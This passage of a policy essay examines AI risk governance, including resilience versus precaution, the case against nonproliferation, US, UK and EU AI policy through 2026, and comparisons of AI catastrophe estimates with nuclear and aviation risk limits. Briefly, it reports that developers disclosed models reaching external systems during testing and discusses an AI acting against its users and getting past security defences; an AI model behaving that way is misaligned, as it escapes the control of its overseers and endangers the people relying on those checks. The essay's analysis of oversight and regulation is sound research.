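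The asteroid example differs from the AI case in two ways, one that supports Narayanan and Kapoor and one that counts against them. The first is that the 1.3% came from orbital calculations that centres in the United States and Europe had checked against one another, and astronomers also knew how earlier alarms had ended. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists three asteroids, including Apophis, for which later observations removed the predicted risk. AI forecasters have no such calculations or record, so nobody could tell when the risk from AI had passed 1%, and a rule that triggers action at that level would not work.

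The other difference is that the astronomers knew how long they could safely wait. In their first warning, they gave the only possible date of impact, almost eight years away, and said that the asteroid would be observable until early April 2025 and again from June 2028. Nobody can give a date by which research will have settled the question for AI, or a date before which no AI catastrophe can happen. Gathering evidence first is therefore a riskier policy for AI than it was for the asteroid.

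## How would resilience and sector-based rules work, and which governments have chosen them?

While researchers gather evidence about AI, people need protection in case the risks prove serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor want it to come mainly from resilience. They took the idea from two legal scholars at Arizona State University, Marchant and Stevens, who in *Resilience* (2017) compare four ways of governing technologies whose risks are very hard to predict.

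### Four approaches to a new technology

Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs. In risk analysis, an agency estimates the danger from scientific data and then decides how far to reduce it. Most regulators prefer this method because they most need to know how large the risk is. When data are scarce, though, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, that differed by a factor of 1,600 despite using the same experimental evidence. The problem is worse for new technologies. Toxicologists can predict an ordinary chemical's toxicity fairly well from its structure, but this fails for most nanomaterials, whose effects also depend on the size and surface of the particles.

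Precaution means holding a technology back until its makers have shown that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens see some merit in this for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. They object that supporters rarely specify how much evidence of danger should justify holding a technology back, or how much evidence of safety should be enough to allow it. Supporters also tend to ignore the harm that delay can cause, such as the deaths of some patients while a government holds up a good medicine.

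Liability and resilience deal with harm after it has happened. Under liability, injured people sue and the maker pays, which gives other makers a reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than risk analysis or precaution, but they note that it can be hard to prove what caused an injury and that fear of lawsuits can deter useful work. Liability is also limited in the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

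Resilience is a system's capacity to cope with harm and keep working. Marchant and Stevens propose measures that help an authority notice trouble and change course, such as a duty to keep monitoring a product after it goes on sale, or a law that expires unless legislators renew it. They also propose measures that limit the damage directly, such as stockpiles, back-up systems and kill switches.

Marchant and Stevens don't offer resilience as a full substitute for risk analysis and precaution, and a summary from their law school, ASU College of Law, states that it cannot and should not be one. In the article, they grant in a parenthesis that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Human extinction would be completely irreversible, and a permanent loss of control would come close. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these risks aren't likely,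 but that would be a claim about probability, which they decline to estimate. They could also reply that precaution would fail even if the danger were real, which they argue at much greater length.

### Resilience as prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor also define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens do. They distinguish a shock from the harm it may cause. If someone steals a powerful model, or a company releases an open model with a dangerous new ability, that is a shock, but nobody has been hurt yet. Their definition of resilience includes reducing the chance that such a shock leads to harm, so a filter that blocks a fraudulent email counts, even though it works before there is any damage to repair. Without this broader definition, resilience would offer little against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

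They sort resilience measures into four groups and hope that people with very different expectations about AI can agree on those in the first three rows of this table.

| Purpose | Examples | Could both sides accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building knowledge and skills | Research on risks, transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Yes |
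| Warning and defence | Early-warning systems, AI tools for defenders, reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Disputed, since it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain |

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading powerful AI widely is a gamble that their view of the technology is right. They recommend doing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

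Changing course may be harder than advocates of resilience suggest. Once a company has released an open model, it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Administrative law in most countries also tends to make agencies go through long, burdensome procedures every time they change direction, according to the 2018 paper *Advancing Resilience through Law*. By then, scholars had proposed more flexible systems, but governments had generally not adopted them. A country that opts for resilience would need to fix this problem before spreading AI widely.

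### From phishing to bioweapons

Phishing shows how these defences are supposed to work. A criminal trying to break into a company might use AI to scan social media for employees, choose a target, write a convincing personal email and then use the stolen password. Most of these tasks look innocent on their own. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a request for a sales campaign from one for a fraud. If its developer trains it to refuse whenever fraud is possible, it will refuse many honest users, but otherwise it will write the criminal's email.

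Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where the attack arrives. Mail services can detect suspicious patterns, browsers can block malicious websites, operating systems can limit what an intruder does, and employers can train their staff. These defences were developed over decades to stop human criminals, and they work whether or not AI wrote the message.

Several defences can stop attacks that one would miss, provided they don't all fail together. Suppose an attack must get past five defences, each of which stops 80% of attempts independently of the others. About 1 in 3,100 attempts (0.2⁵) would succeed. But if any trick that defeats one defence also defeats the other four, 20% would succeed, the same as with a single defence. Even with five independent defences, a criminal who makes 10,000 attempts to defraud a bank's customers should expect about three successes, and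 the bank can refund those customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to bioweapons. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do, but they see this as no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online. An attacker also needs materials and equipment. Governments can restrict these, and companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against those of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. Such checks would stop a terrorist whether the information came from a chatbot or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, and that fear of AI would do some good if it led them to spend more.

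Their argument is sound up to a point, since better screening harms no one, but it assumes that attackers have not been held back by a lack of information. If AI can also coach someone through difficult laboratory work, more people will reach the stage where screening is the only obstacle left. There is also less room for failure than with phishing. If a pathogen spreads from person to person, three successes in 10,000 attempts would be intolerable, and one might be too many.

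Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against an AI system that acts against its users' intentions, because to do great damage it would have to get past the same financial controls and network security as a human criminal. They see deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on with help from other AI. All of this depends on the defences staying independent of the system they are meant to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI widely, but if a bank's security software runs on the same model as the system attacking it, a flaw in that model could disable both. They therefore want many competing models, which is one reason they oppose nonproliferation.

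### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that limits on who may build capable AI models would be hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge needed to build such a model is already widespread. Training a leading model is expensive, but national governments and very rich companies can afford it, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost. A person planning an attack can ignore a licensing law. A government could monitor the data centres where companies train models, but as costs fell, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller ones. The policy would therefore become more intrusive while protecting people less. It would also require more international coordination than governments have ever achieved.

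Advocates of resilience fear that permitting only a few models would create single points of failure, because thousands of products would share each model's flaws. Similarly, computer worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

Such a policy would also give power to the companies that remained. Only their employees would have the close access to the most advanced models that some safety research requires. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a habit of central control would also affect how AI is designed. A developer that distrusts its users may leave safety decisions to the model itself and give it more private information, such as a user's search history, so that it can judge people's intentions. These choices would give AI systems more autonomy and reach, which is what people who fear superintelligence most want to avoid.

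These are good reasons not to depend on nonproliferation alone, but weaker reasons to reject it entirely. A control that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability can still be worth having if hospitals and software firms use the time to prepare. Computer chips are also easier to control than knowledge. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, states that the United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many critical parts of chip manufacturing. Licences are also not the only cause of concentration. Many hospitals and banks could come to rely on the same few models because those models are the best, and a government that had rejected licensing would still face the problem of shared flaws.

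### What sector regulators do

In a sector-based system, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration are responsible for requiring the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A company that wants to sell software for detecting tumours must tell the agency what the software is for and provide evidence that it works for that purpose. Once the product is on sale, the company must report serious injuries, and the agency can have a dangerous product withdrawn. These rules apply precaution to a single use, so the company can develop whatever model it likes but must comply with them to sell it to hospitals as a medical device.

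Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show why medicine adopts AI slowly. The software company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The example supports their claim that good test scores are a poor guide to performance in use. It also shows that a faulty product can reach patients in a sector with a strong regulator.

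US financial regulators learned from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Many people think automated high-speed trading played a part. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Within weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved circuit breakers, which paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The regulator did not have to understand every trading program to do this, and the pause applied to human traders as well.

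Regulators could learn from the Flash Crash because the damage was limited and largely reversible. They also had clear authority over the exchanges. Authority over an unreleased general-purpose model is much less clear. A medicines agency has no reason to inspect the model until somebody sells it for medical use, nor does a financial regulator until a bank adopts it. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had reached external systems during testing, before any sector regulator would normally have been involved.

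### The United States

The Trump administration's Action Plan of July 2025 overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals more than its attacks on regulation suggest. The administration calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", tells federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder it, and encourages open models. But the plan also proposes a centre where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI threats, as well as plans for responding when AI systems fail. It would require every institution with federal research funding to order DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. This is almost exactly the defence against bioweapons that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, though the rule wouldn't cover private buyers without federal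 funding.

Other parts of the plan depart from their advice. The administration wants stronger export controls on chips, which are a form of nonproliferation aimed at foreign rivals. It also wants a government centre to work with developers to test the most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whatever the models' intended use.

The Trump administration justifies its AI action plan by citing competition and growth, and the plan contains no estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the preamble, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and it acknowledges that developers often cannot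 explain why a model produced a particular output.

In December 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order against state AI laws. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and makes some federal broadband money unavailable to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Trump's main reasons are that fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. His underlying concern is a race with "adversaries for supremacy". The order does not address how likely a catastrophe is.

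The only target named in the order is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. That law covers how companies use AI to make decisions about people, so it is ordinary technology regulation and has little to do with superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider entrenched discrimination a serious risk of AI, and on this point the administration wants less regulation than the approach they defend. A White House legislative proposal, summarised in the AGORA archive's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would also override state AI laws and would create no new regulatory bodies.

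In 2026 the administration began paying more attention to the developers of the most capable models. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an executive order issued on 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to new models, mainly so that officials and infrastructure companies can find and fix software vulnerabilities, but expressly rejects any mandatory licence. Another law firm, King & Spalding, reports that the access can begin up to 30 days before release. The firm also quotes the White House as denying that it was overseeing models at all, because such oversight would have "chilling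 effects on free speech and innovation."

In August, leading AI companies agreed to a more detailed framework for these reviews. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this works like a licensing system in which the president, without clear authority from Congress, decides when companies may release their models. If that is right, the United States now has some of the central control that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against, without the transparency that they and many of their critics want.

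The accord that Trump signed with the heads of six companies on 29 September is public. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

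1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

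These commitments resemble frontier regulation except that they have no legal force, so a company that ignores its auditor breaks no new law. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text includes an acknowledgment that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Some members of Congress have since proposed binding rules.

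Trump's reasons that day were again growth and competition with China. He promised never to stifle a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and described a race with no second place. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who disagreed, said the technology had very real risks. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce them. None of the three gave a probability in the remarks NPR reported.

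### The United Kingdom

Britain is the clearest case of a government choosing sector-based regulation on principle. In March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, with no new AI regulator or general AI law. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the principles as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. A medicines regulator and a financial regulator would work towards the same aims with different rules.

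British ministers feared that rigid legislation would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new developments. Their white paper came close to arguing from a low probability when it gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. But it included no figure or calculation, and it used the example to explain what a central risk team should watch for, not why Britain needed no AI law. In February 2024, the same government argued from a lack of evidence, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, when it said that every country would eventually have to legislate once people understood the risks better.

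Labour kept this approach after coming to power in July 2024. Deniston's *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan"* traces it to the party's Conservative predecessors. The UK government's January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* focused on growth and promised to increase the country's own AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. At the launch, Prime Minister Keir Starmer complained that fear of new technology often makes people miss opportunities, and said the "far bigger risk" was being left behind. An article in Just Security quotes him as calling what people fear a "small risk", but the phrase is in square brackets, so it may not be his wording. He was urging public servants to adopt AI, so the remark is weak evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

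British ministers did not think sector regulators could handle everything. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the government confirmed it would publish draft legislation on critical risks from frontier AI. By late 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September.

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, took a different tone in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. He wants an international agreement covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He didn't present this as a response to a new probability estimate. He has indicated that international principles should come before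 a British bill, so domestic regulation has changed little.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes rules for AI models, but most of its rules depend on how AI is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people. It imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses, including many medical devices and systems for hiring staff, deciding who gets credit and running critical infrastructure. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Most other uses face few or no new obligations.

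Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this method even though it regulates uses of AI. They argue that tasks within a field can differ in risk more than the fields themselves do. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or to read scanned forms, and a rule that treated all AI in insurance as high-risk would burden both uses. The Act's exemptions for narrow tasks partly answer this objection, but companies still have to work out whether they qualify.

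Since August 2025 the Act has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it doesn't need a licence to begin training. In an explanatory passage, EU legislators mention chemical and biological weapons and unintended problems of control among the possible dangers.

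One of the EU's reasons for legislating was to prevent different national rules from fragmenting the European market, just as Trump objects to a patchwork of state laws. The EU responded with binding common rules, while Trump moved to block state laws before there was a federal standard to replace them. Avoiding inconsistency is therefore a good reason to have one set of rules, but it doesn't help decide how strict they should be.

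EU legislators also cite health, safety and fundamental rights. Their AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act leaves each company to define its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk.

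## How do low AI estimates compare with the limits used in nuclear power and aviation?

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and developers have to show that their products meet it. Several nuclear and aviation regulators publish that level as a number, so anyone can compare it with an estimate of AI catastrophe.

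### Who makes the objection

Neil Thompson remarked that the risks AI experts reported would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation, repeating a common complaint. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has made the same point in talks and interviews. He compares the double-digit chances of disaster that some heads of AI companies have given with the tiny chance of a meltdown that nuclear regulators accept.

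In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged AI companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. He told the Guardian that it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about their systems. His precedent was the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Before the test, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The Guardian gave Compton's limit as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's account.

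Compton's limit applied to a single test, so it can be compared directly with a cumulative forecast. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 is almost 1,300 times Compton's limit of three in a million, and the AI experts' 3% estimate is 10,000 times the limit. But Compton set the limit for himself in wartime, so it has less authority than a regulator's.

The broadest collection of official limits is *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a survey posted on the internet forum LessWrong. It covers buildings, bridges, dams, cars, aircraft, rockets, reactors and substances that cause cancer. The European standard for a concert hall aims for a chance of structural failure of no more than 1 in 10 million a year. A rocket launch in the United States may expose the most endangered member of the public to a risk of at most 1 in a million. The survey argues that many people are "too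 comfortable with probabilities of human extinction" far above the risks that regulators accept for one person. But it also argues against making AI companies meet a numerical limit, because they might respond with "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments."

### Individual risk, societal risk and ALARP

A risk limit sets a maximum likelihood for harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a regulator can set one such limit or several, with lower probabilities for worse outcomes. Regulators also have to choose whose risk to measure.

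Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed by an activity. Societal risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills at least a given number of people at once. Suppose two identical chemical plants, one with ten neighbours and the other with 10,000, each have a 1 in a million chance per year of an explosion that would kill all their neighbours. Every neighbour of either plant faces the same individual risk, and only a measure of societal risk would show that an explosion at the second plant would kill far more people.

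Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses both measures. Its inspectors judge a plant with the help of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which the office revised in 2020. The main figures, all per year, are these:

| Who is at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| One member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
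| 100 or more people, in accidents at one site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its risk reduction is worth. Suppose a £2 million pump would prevent harm valued at £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the pump, but the operator might still have to buy it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* applies the same idea to rockets. Under these guidelines, a tolerable risk becomes acceptable only when the applicant has clearly shown that doing more is not reasonably practicable.

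Below the lower level, ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements because their time is better spent elsewhere, but the law still requires the operator to make any that are reasonably practicable.

The limit for 100 deaths goes back to a 1990 report on a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. The report concluded that an accident killing between one hundred and several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. ONR counts immediate deaths and later deaths from cancer, but only within the UK and for 100 years after the accident. An earlier version of the target limited the release of two radioactive substances. ONR replaced it partly because nobody could find a satisfactory way to convert the quantity released into a number of deaths.

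These figures are not legally binding. ONR tells inspectors to treat them as approximate and to take a pessimistic view when a plant only just meets one. The draft of a new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the numbers in the table. Under the draft, an existing plant that exceeds an upper level may keep running only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable step would reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then ask for a plan to bring the risk down. If the operator can't show this, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down.

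### Limits in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, published safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of a prompt death from all other accidents. Accidents kill somewhere around 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so this goal is about 1 in 2 million a year. The risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The goals are not regulations, but the NRC has used them in deciding, for instance, whether existing plants need improvements.

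Engineers find it easier to estimate how often a reactor's fuel will overheat and melt than how many people will die as a result. Many countries therefore also set targets for damage to the reactor core and for a large release of radioactive material. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives these, per reactor and per year:

| Country | Core damage | Large release |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
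| Canada | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| France, Russia | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Core damage may not kill anyone, because the containment building around the reactor may hold. According to EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, studies of severe accidents show a significant margin between the American targets for core damage and early release and the health goals, which limit deaths. A plant that only just met the targets would probably be well within the health goals. Comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the 1 in 10,000 target for core damage therefore applies a generous limit that was set for a much milder event.

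American officials have also considered giving extra weight to large accidents. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a 1980 trial proposal from the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety. Like the British, the committee paired an upper limit with a lower goal. It also proposed a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is an exponent, one accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. The two health goals of 1986 don't include this weighting.

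Aviation's best-known limit applies to catastrophic failures, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each possible catastrophic failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may be able to cause one.

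The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total directly would have been very laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion.

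The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft, and it is based on a rough guess at how many kinds of failure there are. The FAA warns that it is not a target for accident rates. If a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with exactly that probability per hour has a 6% chance of happening to at least one of them.

American dam guidelines deal more directly with the number of deaths. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs many large dams in the western states, plots the yearly probability of failure against the number of people who would die. Where its limit line has a slope of minus one on a logarithmic chart, a dam that could drown 1,000 people must be a hundred times less likely to fail than one that could drown ten, so the limit on expected deaths per year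 (the probability multiplied by the death toll) is the same for both. The bureau also applies ALARP to all dams, including those below the line.

### How operators show that they comply

No reactor has run for 100,000 years, so an operator can't show from experience that a serious accident happens less than once in that time. Engineers instead calculate the probability from failures that are common enough to measure.

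One method is the fault tree, in which an engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of all power to a reactor's cooling pumps, and works backwards to each combination of faults that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in ten years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of losing all power is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. But if an event such as a flood disables both generators in one of every 200 power cuts, the probability rises to about 1 in 2,000. The FAA recommends a separate study of whether supposedly independent parts could fail together.

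An event tree works forwards from a fault to its possible consequences. The containment building may hold or leak, and the wind may carry radioactive material towards a town or out to sea. In ONR's example, a facility that just meets the limits on releases has a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000 before allowing for the weather. Accounting for wind and weather reduces this to about 2 in 100,000 for a person just outside the site. Probabilistic safety analysis combines such calculations for the whole plant.

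The operator then sets out its conclusions in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough. In Britain, operating a nuclear installation requires a licence from ONR, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. The safety case must cover the plant's whole life, identify what the operator doesn't know, and include enough caution to make up for those gaps.

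In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with firm requirements, so a low calculated probability is not enough by itself. For example, the FAA bans designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. It will also reject a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

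Nuclear regulators set safety rules for years without using probabilities. The US Congress required adequate protection of the public in 1954, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no method existed for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. In the meantime, officials imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. A government can therefore set strict rules for a risk it cannot estimate, and the lack of a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe does not by itself favour ordinary regulation.

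ONR also has a rule to err on the side of safety when the size of a hazard is unknown. An operator that cannot show that a radiological hazard is absent should assume a suitable hazard and justify the choice. For a speculative risk, Narayanan and Kapoor would do the opposite and ask the people who want restrictions to supply the evidence.

AI companies are a long way from being able to produce a nuclear-style calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that established risk methods are still used comparatively little for the most capable AI systems. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published work measures what a model can do. Such measurements could go into a risk calculation, but they don't show how likely anyone is to be hurt. The comparison below therefore has to use forecasters' opinions instead of an engineering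 analysis, which is one of several reasons people give for doubting that it is fair.

### The comparison with nuclear limits

A 0.38% risk spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100 is about 5 in 100,000 a year, and a 3% risk is about 4 in 10,000 a year. Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120 is about 5 in 100 million a year.

If AI causes human extinction, everybody or nearly everybody dies, so each person's risk is the same as the probability of the event. At 0.38%, this risk is about half the British limit for a member of the public, but 49 times the level below which inspectors are no longer concerned. At 3%, it is four times the public limit, but still within the limit for a nuclear worker, which is ten times the public one.

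In British nuclear regulation, an operator whose risk falls in the tolerable band still needs a licence and a safety case, and must make every improvement whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a regulator applied similar rules to AI, developers would face much stricter control than advocates of ordinary technology regulation want, even if the regulator accepted the superforecasters' figure and used only the limit on individual risk.

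The individual test is also lenient when applied to AI. According to the NRC's history, limits of this kind protect the people most at risk, who live closest to a plant, while most of the population faces much less danger. AI extinction would put all eight billion people at the highest level of risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for each of them amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year.

Both tournament estimates exceed ONR's upper limit for societal risk, which is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 100 or more people. Extinction falls within that wording. The risk is five times the limit at 0.38% and 39 times the limit at 3%, even though this comparison treats the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than the death of 100 people.

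If the limit instead tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, as on the sloping part of the dam chart, it falls to 1 in 8 trillion a year for eight billion deaths, which is 80 million times as many as 100. The superforecasters' estimate is 390 million times that limit. Using the American committee's proposed risk-aversion coefficient as an exponent would make the estimate about 15 billion times the limit.

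The table shows each yearly estimate divided by the limit. A result below 1 is a pass.

| Test | Yearly limit | Fodor, 0.0005% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | AI experts, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK individual risk, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 4 |
| UK individual risk, lower level | 1 in a million | 0.05 | 49 | 390 |
| US goal for prompt deaths | about 1 in 2 million | 0.1 | 98 | 780 |
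| UK limit for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 39 |
| UK lower level for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 490 | 3,900 |
| UK limit for 100 deaths, in proportion to deaths | 1 in 8 trillion | 400,000 | 390 million | 3.1 billion |

The result depends heavily on which societal test one chooses. The fivefold excess is a minimum, because hardly anyone would accept the same probability for eight billion deaths as for 100. The figure of 390 million comes from applying a rule for dams and reactors to a disaster millions of times larger than any its designers had in mind. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and even that natural risk is 80,000 times the proportional limit. One could reasonably set the limit for extinction well below 1 in 100,000 a year without believing that anyone can calculate it to be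 1 in 8 trillion.

People also fear AI catastrophes short of extinction. The tournament's median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. If everyone were equally likely to be a victim, each person's risk of death would be at least a tenth of the probability of the event. That is at least 3 in 100,000 a year on the superforecasters' estimate, which is inside the tolerable band, and at least 1.6 in 10,000 on the experts', which is above the limit. The annual probability of the event itself is 28 times ONR's limit for 100 deaths on the superforecasters' estimate and about 160 times on the experts'. These limits apply only to deaths, so they don't cover a permanent loss of human control without mass death.

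### The comparison with aviation

The ten-million-fold ratio between a 1% chance of AI catastrophe and the FAA's one in a billion isn't meaningful, because the two numbers measure different things. The 1% covers several decades and every way AI could cause the event, while the FAA's number covers one kind of failure in one hour of flight.

The AI estimates can be compared with aviation's hourly limits by treating AI as a single aircraft that never lands. A 0.38% chance of extinction over 78 years is about 6 in a billion per hour, and a 3% chance is about 45 in a billion. These rates are about six and 45 times the limit for one kind of failure, but both are below the 1 in 10 million per hour that the British officials allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. At that limit, an airliner flying continuously for 78 years would have a 6.6% chance of a catastrophic failure.

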